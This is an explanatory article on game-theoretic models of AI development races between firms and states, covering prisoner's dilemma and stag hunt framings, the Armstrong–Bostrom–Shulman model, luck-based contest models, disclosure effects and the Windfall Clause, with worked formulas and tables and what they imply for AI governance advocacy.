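# Game-theoretic models of AI races and what they imply for the value of governance advocacy

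## What a race model contains and why it bears on advocacy

Race models come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They describe rivals, usually companies or states, who compete to be first with a powerful technology, usually advanced AI. Each rival can get there sooner by taking less care over safety, but any disaster this causes would hurt all of them, including the winner. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling used similar games to study arms races and nuclear deterrence, and a 2013 model by three researchers at Oxford applied the approach to AI.

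Governance advocacy means efforts to change what governments and companies do about AI. Race models bear on whether such advocacy causes enough extra racing to cancel out the extra caution it produces. To get officials to act, someone campaigning for a law on safety testing, or for a treaty between the United States and China, has to convince them that AI may soon be extremely powerful. Some officials will conclude that AI needs restraint, but others may conclude that their own country had better have it first.

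Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) has done more harm than good. In this view, the people who gave the warnings inspired the founding of the leading AI companies and are now repeating the mistake with governments, which will respond by developing AI for military use. The evidence is mostly biographical. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by an institute that warned of AI risk, and two of OpenAI's founders signed an open letter on AI safety months before they started the company. These examples show that the warnings and the companies came from the same social circles, but not how much later the companies would have appeared without the warnings. The claim about governments is a forecast based on how the US government treated earlier technologies.

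*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the recent record. It cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the statement on extinction risk two months later, and then a US executive order, a declaration signed by 28 countries at Bletchley Park and several new government safety institutes. The paper infers that governments now consider losing control of AI more harmful than they used to, which makes mutual restraint more plausible. But none of these government measures required a developer to slow down, so they are better evidence that governments are concerned than that they will show restraint.

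Both accounts could be true, in which case the sizes of the two effects matter. A race model offers a way to compare them on one scale. That may or may not be enough to escape cluelessness, the condition of having no justified view on whether an act makes the world better or worse overall.

### The parts of the game

Most of the models below have two players, typically the United States and China, though some allow any number. Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They concede that treating a state as one player leaves out a good deal, since a government facing an election may prefer policies that don't serve the country's long-term interest.

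Each player in a race model then makes a choice about safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, gives each country two options: a baseline pace, or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Other models let a player pick any safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology works without causing a disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow only the values 1 (a pause) and 0.85 (racing, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe). They take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers whose answers vary widely, so it is best read as an illustration.

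The choice is difficult only if safety work slows development. It does, partly because tests and staged releases take time, and people who work on safety are not working on capability. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the thinking humans do.) If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation before a more capable one replaces it.

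Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a reply from people who favour racing, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and, increasingly, to use as assistants, so slower development would slow their work too. If that is right, slowing down adds little safety, and the tradeoff central to every race model is weaker than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much of the danger calls for legislation, international agreements and other social responses, which take time however good the AI is. An essay in TIME lists the amount of safety gained by slowing down among the factors that determine what sort of game the players are in. That amount is an empirical quantity, which race models take as given.

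Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values each outcome. A race model needs payoffs for at least three outcomes, which are winning safely, a rival winning safely, and a disaster. Several models set the payoff for a rival's safe victory using enmity, which is how much worse a player finds that outcome than its own safe victory. Enmity runs from 0, where the player doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

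A race model also specifies what players know about each other's capability, which is a player's ability to build the technology, not counting anything it gains by cutting safety. With private information, each player knows only its own capability, and with public information, every player knows everyone's.

The last part is equilibrium, which the modeller uses to derive an outcome from the other parts. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than their favourite coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left would drink alone. The definition doesn't determine which shop they end up in, or guarantee that an equilibrium is good for anyone. Most race models are built to compute the disaster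 risk, which is the probability, in equilibrium, that the race ends in a disaster.

### One table, two games

Two rivals can end up racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose two countries are developing AGI, and coming first is worth 10 points while coming second is worth 2. If both are careful, or both race, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it has a 75 per cent chance of coming first. If either or both race, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which each country loses 10 points, an expected loss of 1 point each. Each cell in the table gives Country 1's expected payoff, then Country 2's.

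| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by being careful. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. Country 1 does better by racing either way, and so does Country 2. They both race and get 5 each, although both would have preferred the 6 they would each get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. It is named after a story about two suspects in separate rooms, each of whom gains by betraying the other whatever the other does.

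If the disaster costs each country 30 points rather than 10, and everything else stays the same, the expected loss rises to 3.

| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country facing a careful rival now gets 5 by racing and 6 by being careful, so mutual caution has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because a country that is careful while its rival races gets 1 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. They also call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

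The tables follow the model of Abraham and colleagues, who give the exact point at which one game turns into the other. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country still beats a racing one, and *c* the expected loss that each country suffers if anyone races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when the inequality runs the other way. The left-hand side is what a country gains in the contest by racing against a careful rival. In the example it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which lies between the two expected losses of 1 and 3.

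A stag hunt can still end in a race, because each country will be careful only if it is confident enough that the other will be too. By the same algebra, caution is the better choice only when *q*, the probability that the rival is careful, is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. In the second table, this threshold is two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or be careful will therefore race, even though both countries would be better off if neither did.

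The two games also call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, it may be enough for each side to verify that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves nothing, because each side would race even if it knew the other was holding back. The payoffs have to change, for example through sanctions on whoever breaks an agreement.

So much depends on which game the real contest resembles, and researchers disagree about that. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They say the assumptions that give the United States a reason to race, above all that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing risks a great-power war and a loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in steps. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing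 alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They first cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, but the dilemma remains because racing alone still beats mutual restraint. They then also cut the value of racing alone to 3, on the ground that coming first may not let a country dominate the others. Racing is then no longer the better choice whatever the rival does, because it only ties with restraint when the rival holds back.

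The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but the exercise still shows where the disagreement lies. Convincing everyone that a two-sided race would be terrible doesn't get anyone out of a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement that matters is over how a country expects to fare if it races and its rival doesn't, and that depends on facts about AI and power that aren't in the payoff table.

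The answer can also depend on one assumption about risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full risk arises even if only one country races, so a country facing a racing rival gains no safety by holding back. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A country that holds back then still lowers the danger somewhat, because it might win anyway. If it fears disaster enough, it will hold back whatever its rival does.

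### Moving one parameter

The change from the first table to the second is an example of a comparative static, which shows how a model's equilibrium changes when one parameter changes and everything else stays fixed. Most of what race models offer policy takes this form. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), for instance, examines the effects of changing three parameters in a race between two states: the rivals' relative technical knowledge, how sharply safety trades off against performance, and enmity.

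Advocacy can affect a model's outcome only by changing one of its parameters. One example is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add this promise to the Oxford model and find that it changes firms' predicted behavior only by multiplying enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). Here *t* is the share that firms pledge, and *d* is how much a firm dislikes the money going to good causes, measured on the same scale as enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.4, the factor is 0.625, and rivals with an enmity of 0.8 behave as if their enmity were 0.5.

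A campaign about AI risk can change several parameters at once. Warnings of catastrophe raise the loss that governments expect from a disaster, and claims about how powerful AI will be raise the gap they see between coming first and coming second. In the example above, a campaign that doubled both would not change the condition for a stag hunt or the trust that a stag hunt requires. If the campaign also persuaded a government to start its own project, it would add a player. As Roussel and colleagues point out, governments act on the losses they perceive, so a speech can change how they behave without changing how dangerous the technology is.

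Two cases can test what the models imply. One is chip export controls, the US restrictions since 2022 on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that they are among the few policies that still unite Democrats and Republicans. Their future is less settled. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between robust enforcement and a more transactional approach to China. In a race model, the controls act most directly on the capability gap between the leader and the next player. They may also raise enmity, since China has reason to see them as hostile.

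The other case is strategic-stakes rhetoric, meaning public claims that whoever leads in AI will gain lasting military or political power. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance, and Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", or AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Werner (2024) warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that this framing wins government support at home and gives China a reason to join the race. Chinese experts have since objected to it in similar terms. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the state-run Global Times, that they urged Washington to drop its "winner-takes-all lens". In a model, such talk raises the perceived prize for coming first, and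 probably enmity as well. Much of it comes from officials and AI companies who would talk this way whatever safety campaigners did, so only part of its effect, whatever that turns out to be, is attributable to campaigners.

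## The basic model: how hostility, skill and the number of teams set the level of safety

The effect of a change in enmity or in the capability gap depends on the other conditions of the race. The Oxford model, introduced in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives the exact size of that effect with little more than school algebra. Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal treatment of a race to the bottom on AI safety, and several later models, including theirs, borrow parts of it.

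### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value in that range equally likely. Each team also picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

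For example, a team with capability 1.4 that takes full precautions scores 0.4. A rival with capability 1 can beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.6.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, so *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 10, a weak team can seldom catch a strong one by being reckless, but if *µ* is 0.1, the outcome of the race depends almost entirely on how reckless each team is.

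A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is enmity, which is the same between all teams. Compared with winning safely itself, a team loses *e* if a rival wins safely and 1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is therefore relative to the fear of disaster, and a team that comes to fear disaster more has lower enmity, even if it likes its rivals no better.

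### How a team chooses its safety level

Suppose a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, which makes it slightly more likely to win. If it overtakes a rival with the same safety level, its expected payoff rises from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a gain of *es*. But if it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance. What a team knows about capabilities affects both the gain and the loss, so Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times.

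They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by ε lets a team overtake a leading rival who was less than ε ahead. Capabilities spread evenly over a range of length *µ*, so this adds ε/*µ* to the team's chance of winning, however many teams there are. Setting the gain, *es*/*µ*, equal to the loss, 1/*n*, gives

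*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

with a ceiling of 1. The number of teams matters here because a team pays for its own recklessness only when it wins. With one rival that is half the time, and with four rivals it is a fifth of the time, so each team has less reason to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI developers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, since they knew their staff and funding but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats the case where teams don't know their own capability as a lower bound on what states know, since a real state would have at least some idea of how to build the technology. This case probably fits today's AI companies less well than it fit developers in 2013, because today's companies can compare their systems with those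 already on the market.

With private information, a team can adjust its safety level to its own capability, *x*. More capable teams can be more cautious and, in equilibrium, still win. Suppose there are two teams and each sets its safety level at *x*/*k*, where *k* is still to be found. A team with capability *x* wins if its rival is less capable, which has probability *x*/*µ*, so the added risk of disaster from cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε*x*/*µ*.

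The gain is larger than in the no-information case, because the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do. Each team spends part of its capability on safety and keeps only the fraction 1 − 1/*k* as score. A cut of ε therefore overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by up to ε/(1 − 1/*k*). Balancing the gain against the loss gives *k* = 1 + *e*. The same steps with *n* teams give *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, so that

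*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. With two teams and the maximum enmity of 1, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and any team with a capability of 2 or more takes full precautions.

With public information everyone can see who is ahead, and the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Say the leader's safety level is *s* and the capability gap is *gap*. To win, the second team would have to push its own safety level just below *s* − *gap*, and its expected payoff from winning would be about that much. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent between the two when *s* − *gap* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to

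*s* = *gap*/*e*

with the same ceiling. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by undercutting it. If the leader were less careful, it would run a risk that it didn't need to run. Suppose the gap is 0.25 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win only by dropping to 0.25, for a payoff of 0.25, and it gets the same 0.25 by conceding.

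This calculation includes only the second team's enmity. If the two teams felt differently about each other, the leader's safety level would therefore depend on how much the second team minded the leader winning. Within this model, reassuring the second team makes the race safer, but making the leader less hostile does not.

### From safety levels to disaster risk

Disaster risk is 1 minus the winner's safety level, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table, *k* is again *en* − *e* + 1.

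| Information | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
| Private | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Public | *gap*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

An example shows where these come from. With two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the more capable team has, on average, two-thirds of the maximum capability, or 1.33. With private information, its safety level is half its capability, or 0.67 on average, so the disaster risk is 33 per cent. With public information, its safety level equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. The gap also averages 0.67, but the limit lowers the average safety level to 0.58, so the risk is 42 per cent. The extra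 term in the last row of the table corrects for this limit.

The formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| *µ* | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk falls when enmity falls and when skill matters more. With public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, so halving enmity reduces it by the same amount as doubling *µ*. This is why 42 per cent appears in both the top and bottom rows.

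Reducing enmity lowers risk less under private information than under public information, where the risk disappears as enmity approaches zero. With two teams and *µ* = 1, private information leaves a risk of about 33 per cent even when enmity is almost zero. A weak team that hardly minds losing will still not take full precautions, because doing so would let any weaker rival win, and that rival would be even less careful.

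This is why public information is safer than private information in the bottom row. With private information, even a team with the highest possible capability of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.67, since it doesn't know how far ahead it is. With public information, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 or more knows it can safely take full precautions. A lead that large occurs a quarter of the time. Armstrong and colleagues sum up their results as showing that the danger increases the more the teams know, but they acknowledge this exception for races with low enmity and a low *µ*.

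When *µ* is high, private information is much safer than public information. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its capability is low, and a low-capability team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. With public information, the winner takes risks if even one rival is close behind, however capable both of them are. As *µ* grows, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ with private information, but only in proportion to 1/*µ* with public information.

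Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change *µ*, because it depends mainly on the technology. Funders could, however, favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage. The paper is more hopeful about reducing enmity, since rivals can build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects. Keeping capabilities secret would also lower the risk in some races, but secrecy makes trust harder to build, so pursuing both could be self-defeating.

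### More teams

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The first three rows below keep *µ* at 2 and enmity at 1, and the last two have a higher *µ* and a lower enmity.

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
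| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

With public information, adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two, which is *µ*/(*n* + 1). In the first three rows, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, and the leader's safety level falls with it.

A newcomer that ranks third or lower does not change the public-information result, because the leader responds only to the second team. This bears on the worry that warnings about AI might prompt a government to start its own project. In the model, such a project increases the risk if it narrows the gap between the top two teams, has no effect if it starts far behind and stays there, and reduces the risk if it takes a long lead.

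Extra teams can help when information is private, as the fall from 3 to 1 per cent in the last two rows shows. More rivals still make each team less careful. In those rows, a team with capability 1.5 takes full precautions against one rival and chooses a safety level of only 0.5 against four. But such a team is unlikely to win against four rivals, because at least one of them will probably be stronger and therefore more careful.

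The exception matters little in practice. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when *µ* is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is only about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues would rather see teams merge in most cases, and they don't recommend splitting teams up because of this exception. The separated teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

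Recent models built quite differently also find that more competitors mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well race and hope to win.

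Their model also complicates the case for restricting resources such as computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. The Oxford model can't produce this result because its teams have no budget to divide and instead give up points from their score to be safer.

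Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone, and that share shrinks as the number of labs grows. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

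### Lowering enmity by sharing the prize

Anything that makes the prize less exclusive reduces enmity. The Windfall Clause works this way in the analysis by Bova and colleagues. In the earlier example, pledging half the prize reduced effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.5. With two firms, *µ* = 2 and public information, that would lower the disaster risk from 35 to 23 per cent.

Firms would still have to want to sign the pledge. Bova and colleagues suppose that it takes effect only if every firm signs, so each firm compares its payoff if all sign with its payoff if none do. If the firms pledge the whole prize, none gains by beating the others, so they all take full precautions. Each then gets a guaranteed payoff of 1 − *d*, where *d* again measures how much a firm dislikes the money going to good causes.

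Without the clause, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 2 each expect a payoff of about 0.58, because they might lose the race or everyone might suffer a disaster. They gain from signing if *d* is about 0.4 or less.

Firms have more to gain from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms and an enmity of 1, each firm's expected payoff without the clause is only about 0.07, so each would sign unless it considered the donations more than 93 per cent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues add that nobody should make a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

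A clause can also work after the firms have learned each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader's lead is only large enough for a safety level of 0.5, and *d* is 0.4. If all the firms pledge 62.5 per cent of the prize, the leader can choose full safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 despite the donation. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause has no such reason to sign, because it would give money away without gaining any safety.

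Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that had just won a race for transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to collect. The analysis also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give parts of it away, which fits profits well but not a lasting military advantage. Bova and colleagues leave to future research clauses that would bind competitors that are in different countries and are not firms.

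### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues present the model as a deliberate simplification. When they published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, they added a condition to the summary: the results point to ways of making AI safer if they hold in more realistic models. Several of the simplifications could change the results.

In the model, each team sets its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same equilibrium gradually, as each lowers its standards a little in response to the others. But a commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, objected that a lab might become much more careful once its leaders believed their next system could be catastrophic. If so, it is less clear that a team's knowledge of its own progress adds to the danger, since it could also prompt the team to slow down.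 *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines this possibility with two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed.

In the model, all teams feel the same enmity towards each other. In practice, an American company might mind losing to a Chinese company far more than losing to another American one. A race among friends and enemies could turn out differently from one in which every team feels the average enmity.

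The model also caps enmity at 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, but leave them aside. The public-information formula shows why such teams would matter. If *e* could rise to 2, the leader would need a gap of 2 to be fully safe, but the formula would no longer describe what the second team does. With a gap of 0.5, it would set the leader's safety level at 0.25, and the leader would win even if the second team took no precautions. The leader could therefore be more careful than the formula allows and still win.

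The basic model assumes that the losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome. This is reasonable if the race ends for good when someone wins, but Roussel and colleagues point out that a losing state might carry on and build its own system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well. They find that the more those precautions count relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side can leave safety to the other.

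Finally, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because research involves luck and a team slightly behind may still win. In their model, a team's chance of winning rises with its margin, at a rate set by decisiveness.

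## When knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous

In the Oxford model, a race between bitter rivals is usually more dangerous when each knows the other's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that disclosure can make the same race safer when luck helps decide the winner.

Their basic version otherwise follows the Oxford rules, with two states as the players. They call a state's score its performance.

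### Letting luck into the race

A state's probability of winning is now

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *lead*))

where *lead* is its performance minus its rival's, *m* is decisiveness, and exp(*z*) means 2.718 raised to the power *z*. Economists call a formula like this a contest success function. If *m* is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher performance becomes certain to win, which brings back the Oxford model.

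A state with a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what it could gain by dropping every precaution, wins 62 per cent of the time at *m* = 5 and 99.3 per cent at *m* = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a technology is the next version of an existing one. They also suggest that states expecting fast, certain progress probably believe *m* is high. For instance, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but had narrowed a great deal by 1942.

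Decisiveness affects safety because it determines how much a state gains by cutting corners. Suppose two states are equally capable and know it. If one cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Balancing the gain from this against the added risk of disaster, as in the Oxford model, gives

*s* = 2/(*em*)

with the usual ceiling of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 0.44 if *m* is 5 and only 0.04 if *m* is 50. If *m* is about 2.2 or less, both take full precautions.

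Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that higher decisiveness (*m*) always raises a nonzero disaster risk under private information, and also when states don't know even their own capability. For public information, they show only that the risk is higher in the limit of very high *m* than in the limit of very low *m*. In their simulations of that case, the risk falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

### What each side learns

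Disclosure can raise or lower safety, depending on what it reveals. Suppose luck plays no part in the race, enmity is 0.9, and the leading state has a capability of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.53 whatever its rival's capability, so the risk of disaster is 47 per cent.

Now suppose both capabilities become public. If the rival's capability is 0.9, the leader sees it is only just ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.11, which raises the risk to 89 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.1, the leader can take full precautions and the risk disappears. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often rivals are close and how sharply they cut safety when they are.

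That reaction is weaker when luck helps decide the winner. The table shows the equilibrium with public information, an enmity of 0.9 and *m* = 5. The last column gives the risk if the higher performer always won.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Rival's safety level | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk | Disaster risk without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50% | 56% | 100% |
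| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 70% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 79% | 15% | 0% |

An even race becomes much safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but a lopsided race becomes somewhat more dangerous because the weaker and less careful state sometimes wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe states that are far apart in capability as competing less, and suggest that a state which knows it is behind will often develop safely. When enmity is 0.9, however, the rival becomes slightly less careful as the gap widens. The race gets safer because the leader becomes more careful and wins more often. Without luck, the rival's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity, so it cannot exceed 0.1 when enmity is 0.9 but could reach 0.7 if enmity were 0.3. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment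 in which participants' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, which also gives some reason to doubt that laggards become more careful.

### Where the ranking flips

To compare the average risk under each kind of information, Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Their equations give these risks at four levels of decisiveness:

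| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The ranking flips because the risk under public information falls faster as luck becomes more important. A small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning at a rate of *m* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its current chance. (The journal article mislabels this expression as the effect of changing *m*. It is the effect of changing performance, and the argument works with that correction.) The rate is highest in a tie, where it equals *m*/4, so halving *m* from 10 to 5 halves the gain from cutting safety, from 2.5 to 1.25.

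With public information, states with similar capabilities also perform similarly, so a fall in *m* quickly makes them more careful. With private information, neither state can match its safety level to the other's capability, and their performances are often further apart. If the gap in performance is 0.25, halving *m* from 10 to 5 raises the reward for cutting corners from 0.70 to 0.87, because the state behind now has a real chance of winning by luck. A fall in *m* therefore does less to reduce the temptation to cut corners when information is private.

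States are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. No state can then tell that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a particular rival is close enough to catch. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that learning only one's own capability never makes the race safer, and it makes the race much more dangerous at every level of decisiveness in the table.

At these values, the risk depends far more on how decisive the states believe the race to be than on whether they know who is ahead. Lowering *m* from 5 to 2 cuts the risk under public information from 39 to 4 per cent, whereas the difference between private and public information never exceeds 6 percentage points in the table.

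The figure of 6 is also specific to the simulation. The Oxford formulas showed that public information is safer even without luck in a race with *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5. The values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot happen to be almost exactly those at which disclosure makes no difference without luck.

### A correction to the no-luck condition

The article gives a condition for public information to be more dangerous than private information when there is no luck:

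*µ* > ((*e* + 1)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*)

The cube appears to be a mistake. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and *µ* of at least *e* + 1, the risk under private information is (*e* + 1)²/(3*µ*²). The risk under public information simplifies to (3*µe* − *e*²)/(3*µ*²). The second is larger when

*µ* > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*)

which has a square where the article has a cube. The race with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1 is a quick check. The printed condition requires *µ* to be above 3, so it implies that public information is no more dangerous in this race. In fact the risk is 42 per cent with public information and 33 per cent with private information, as the corrected threshold of 1.67 implies.

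With the correction, the warning about disclosure applies more widely. If enmity is above about 0.62, the corrected threshold is lower than *e* + 1, so public information is more dangerous throughout the range where the condition applies.

The simulated race lies outside that range because its *µ* of 1.44 is below *e* + 1 = 1.9. The Oxford formula for *µ* below that threshold gives a risk of 49.47 per cent under private information and 49.48 per cent under public information. The printed condition doesn't affect the simulation or the flip near *m* = 6.

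### When the loser's precautions count

A race may involve several dangerous tests by both sides before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average:

*γ* × the winner's safety level + (1 − *γ*) × the loser's

The weight *γ* runs from 1, where only the winner's precautions matter, down to 0.5, where both sides' matter equally.

The race becomes more dangerous as *γ* falls because some of the benefit of a state's precautions now arrives only if its rival wins, an outcome the state values less. Economists call this a public-good problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it to air pollution, where countries have cut emissions of nitrogen oxides much less than emissions of sulphur, whose damage falls mostly at home.

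If states don't know their own capability, the weighting multiplies the safety level they would otherwise choose by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), apart from the effect of the ceiling. With *µ* again at 1.44, enmity at 0.9 and no luck, both states choose a safety level of 0.8 when only the winner's precautions count. That level falls to 0.44 when both sides' precautions count equally, and the disaster risk rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

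Private information creates another problem when enmity is below 1. The weakest states become more careful, because their precautions matter even if they lose. The least careful states are then those of moderately high capability, which are more likely to win. The article uses simulations to study public information, and in these the risk also rises as the loser's precautions matter more. The rise is especially sharp when decisiveness is high, so a race can become extremely dangerous even between states with fairly low enmity.

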